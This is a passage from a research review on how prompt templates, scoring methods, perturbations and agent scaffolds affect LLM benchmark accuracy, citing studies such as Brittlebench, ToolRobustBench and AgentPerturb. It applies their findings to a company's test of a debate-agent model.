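*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that both ways of scoring exaggerate the problem. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and used another language model as a judge to compare each written reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points when they ranked the options by probability, but 0.5 points when they used the judge. On mathematics problems, a careful parser that recognised equivalent expressions gave results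 about as steady as the judge's.

Human readers largely agreed with the judge. They checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and 73% of the questions had the same verdict under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that templates matter little. The other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once, and on GPQA 48% did.

A judge also adds some variation. In that experiment, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when the model judged them itself and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges each compared pairs of responses under two equivalent prompts. One judge preferred the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and the other on 7. Ten questions give only a rough estimate, and choosing the better of two responses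 is harder than checking a reply against a known answer.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that changing the format of the judge's prompt shifted tool-call scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and agent model, though the effect differed for another. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that testers should measure how sensitive a judge is before relying on it to remove sensitivity from a benchmark. Because the company's questions have definite answers, the company would do better to improve its parser and read the doubtful cases by hand.

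#### What remains after better scoring

*Brittlebench* mostly tested different prompt changes from those Hua and colleagues tested, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the answer format. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, with GPT-5 as an exception. The large drops came from typos, odd spacing and extra characters, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

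Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. They score each answer as $Y = 1$ if it is right and $Y = 0$ if it is wrong, then split the variance into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

The first part of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second from the model answering the same question correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others. Suppose a model always solves 70% of questions, never solves 10%, and solves each of the remaining 20% under half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 80% and the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Differences between prompts account for 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31% of the total.

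In the experiments, the prompt's share reached about half for some models, which doesn't mean their accuracy halved. The share is an upper bound on the prompt's effect, because the team ran each version once and could not separate that effect from ordinary randomness.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* finds that even varied training leaves much of a model's sensitivity to the prompt template. It covers four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, tuned in several ways on one or many templates and then tested on unfamiliar tasks. The gap between a model's scores on the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of its average score.

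On average, 54% of the variation on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, which no fixed ranking of the templates could explain. A layout that makes one question harder may make another easier. If the company's model switches to a new layout and gets 40 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 30 right that it used to get wrong, the 40 losses would not show that it had memorised responses to the old layout for those questions.

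The scoring method matters here too, but in the opposite direction to Hua and colleagues' results. The gap between templates shrank when the model only had to rank the possible answers. The main scores measure how closely a reply's wording matches the reference answer, so some of the larger gap could come from phrasing. Phrasing is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the replies examined by hand, the models kept to the expected form but gave different answers.

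### Agents and altered tasks

Agents that use tools can fail for more reasons than a model answering a single question, because they also depend on the files they read and the results their tools return. Four benchmarks from 2026 measure such failures. Some of their changes, such as format perturbations, preserve the task's meaning. Others remove or falsify information, which could make even a perfect reasoner fail, so a drop in accuracy after these changes is not evidence of memorisation.

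#### Changes that preserve meaning

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code that software-repair agents had to work on, without changing what the code did. They used 14 kinds of rewrite, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or renaming a variable. They tested four models in two scaffolds on 54 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted each original task 20 times and each of its 20 rewritten versions once.

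Running every version only once was deliberate. If a budget of $R$ runs per task pays for $K$ runs of each version, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between versions and $\nu$ is the randomness within one. The variance is lowest when $K = 1$. The company could use the same reasoning to estimate its average loss over many new templates, though it would still need repeated runs to learn about any particular one.

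The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by up to 6.7 points. In six of them, the 95% interval for the change excluded zero, compared with about one expected by chance. On SWE-bench Verified, the average cost of a successful attempt also rose in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%.

A rewrite can preserve what a program does and still make the task harder. Some rewrites added unused code containing words from the problem description. One agent searched for such a word and was misled by the unused code. Another noticed the rewrites in the project's history and reversed them before making its final changes.

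*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested simpler changes on seven models, which had to choose a tool, fill in its inputs and interpret the result. Average success fell from 97.9% on unaltered tasks to 93.0% when the tools were renamed. That loss of about 5 points is larger than the company's, yet the models are unlikely to have seen prompts about these tools in training, because the tools were written for the benchmark.

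The researchers then took 30 tasks with altered tool names or descriptions, of which GPT-5.4-mini had solved 21. When they put a clear alternative name beside each altered one, it solved all 30. Apparently the model had failed some tasks because it couldn't tell from the unclear names what the tools were for. The company could run a similar check by adding a line such as "Bob was previously called Agent 2". A recovery in accuracy would be harder to interpret than in the tool test, however, because the line also restores part of the training template.

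#### Changes that corrupt information

The losses in *ToolRobustBench* were far larger when the tools returned incomplete results, with success falling to 14.2% when evidence was missing. Zheng and colleagues asked a person to recover the answers to 60 of these tasks to check whether they were still possible. The person at least partly recovered the answers to all the mildly altered tasks but to only 35% of the most heavily altered ones. Much of the loss on the most heavily altered tasks may therefore come from tasks that no longer contained enough information.

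Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, made 22 kinds of change to 199 tasks and tested 21 models, nearly all of them with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found a similar divide:

| Change | Typical loss |
|---|---|
| Typos and paraphrases | Under 5 points |
| A second tool that resembles the right one | 10 to 20 points |
| Misleading names or descriptions of cost and speed | About 40 points |
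| An error message after the first tool call | About 30 points |

The first row is less precise than it looks, because the 95% interval for each model extends about 7 points either way.

The failures after error messages show how accuracy can drop because of a poor strategy. In 47% of one tuned model's failures after error messages, the model wrote text and never tried the tool again. A tester who saw only the score might have blamed the wording of the error message.

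In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors. They made each of these three changes to the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context and the tool descriptions, giving 12 kinds of change. Ten recent models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, which covers professional work such as banking and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications.

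The researchers also read 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first error was to accept a false value and carry on. In a debate, an agent would make the same kind of mistake by copying a wrong number from another agent's answer. If the company's new template cuts the answers short or mixes them up, its agents could make this mistake whatever template they had trained on.

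### Robustness depends on the scaffold and the benchmark

The same model can lose little accuracy in one test and much more in another. In the tests of rewritten code, Qwen 3.6-27B lost only 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, less than any other model. In OpenCode, a more elaborate scaffold, it lost 5.5 points on the same tasks, more than any other model. MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent but only 0.5 in OpenCode. Losses also varied with the benchmark. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

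*AgentPerturb* tested ten models with a single scaffold, but their rankings on one benchmark were almost independent of their rankings on the other. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its original score on APEX-Agents, the smallest loss of any model, but 28.1% on Toolathlon.

Some of this reshuffling must be due to chance. Each model in *AgentPerturb* attempted each original task once, and with 25 tasks, one task's result can change the score by 4 points. In the tests of rewritten code, three tasks produced about two-thirds of Claude's 6.7-point loss, so a different selection of tasks might have changed the ranking. Averaged over the four models in those tests, however, the simpler scaffold lost less on both benchmarks, dropping 1.3 points versus 1.9 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 versus 3.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

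In the company's test, the debate program is the scaffold. It decides how much of each answer the agents see, when a reply is too long and what happens after a tie. A customer who puts the same tuned model into another program could see a much larger drop than 2 points, or none. The company's result applies to one model in one program on 500 questions, so before describing the model itself as robust or fragile, the company should repeat the test with a second debate program and a second set of questions, and run the base model in both programs.
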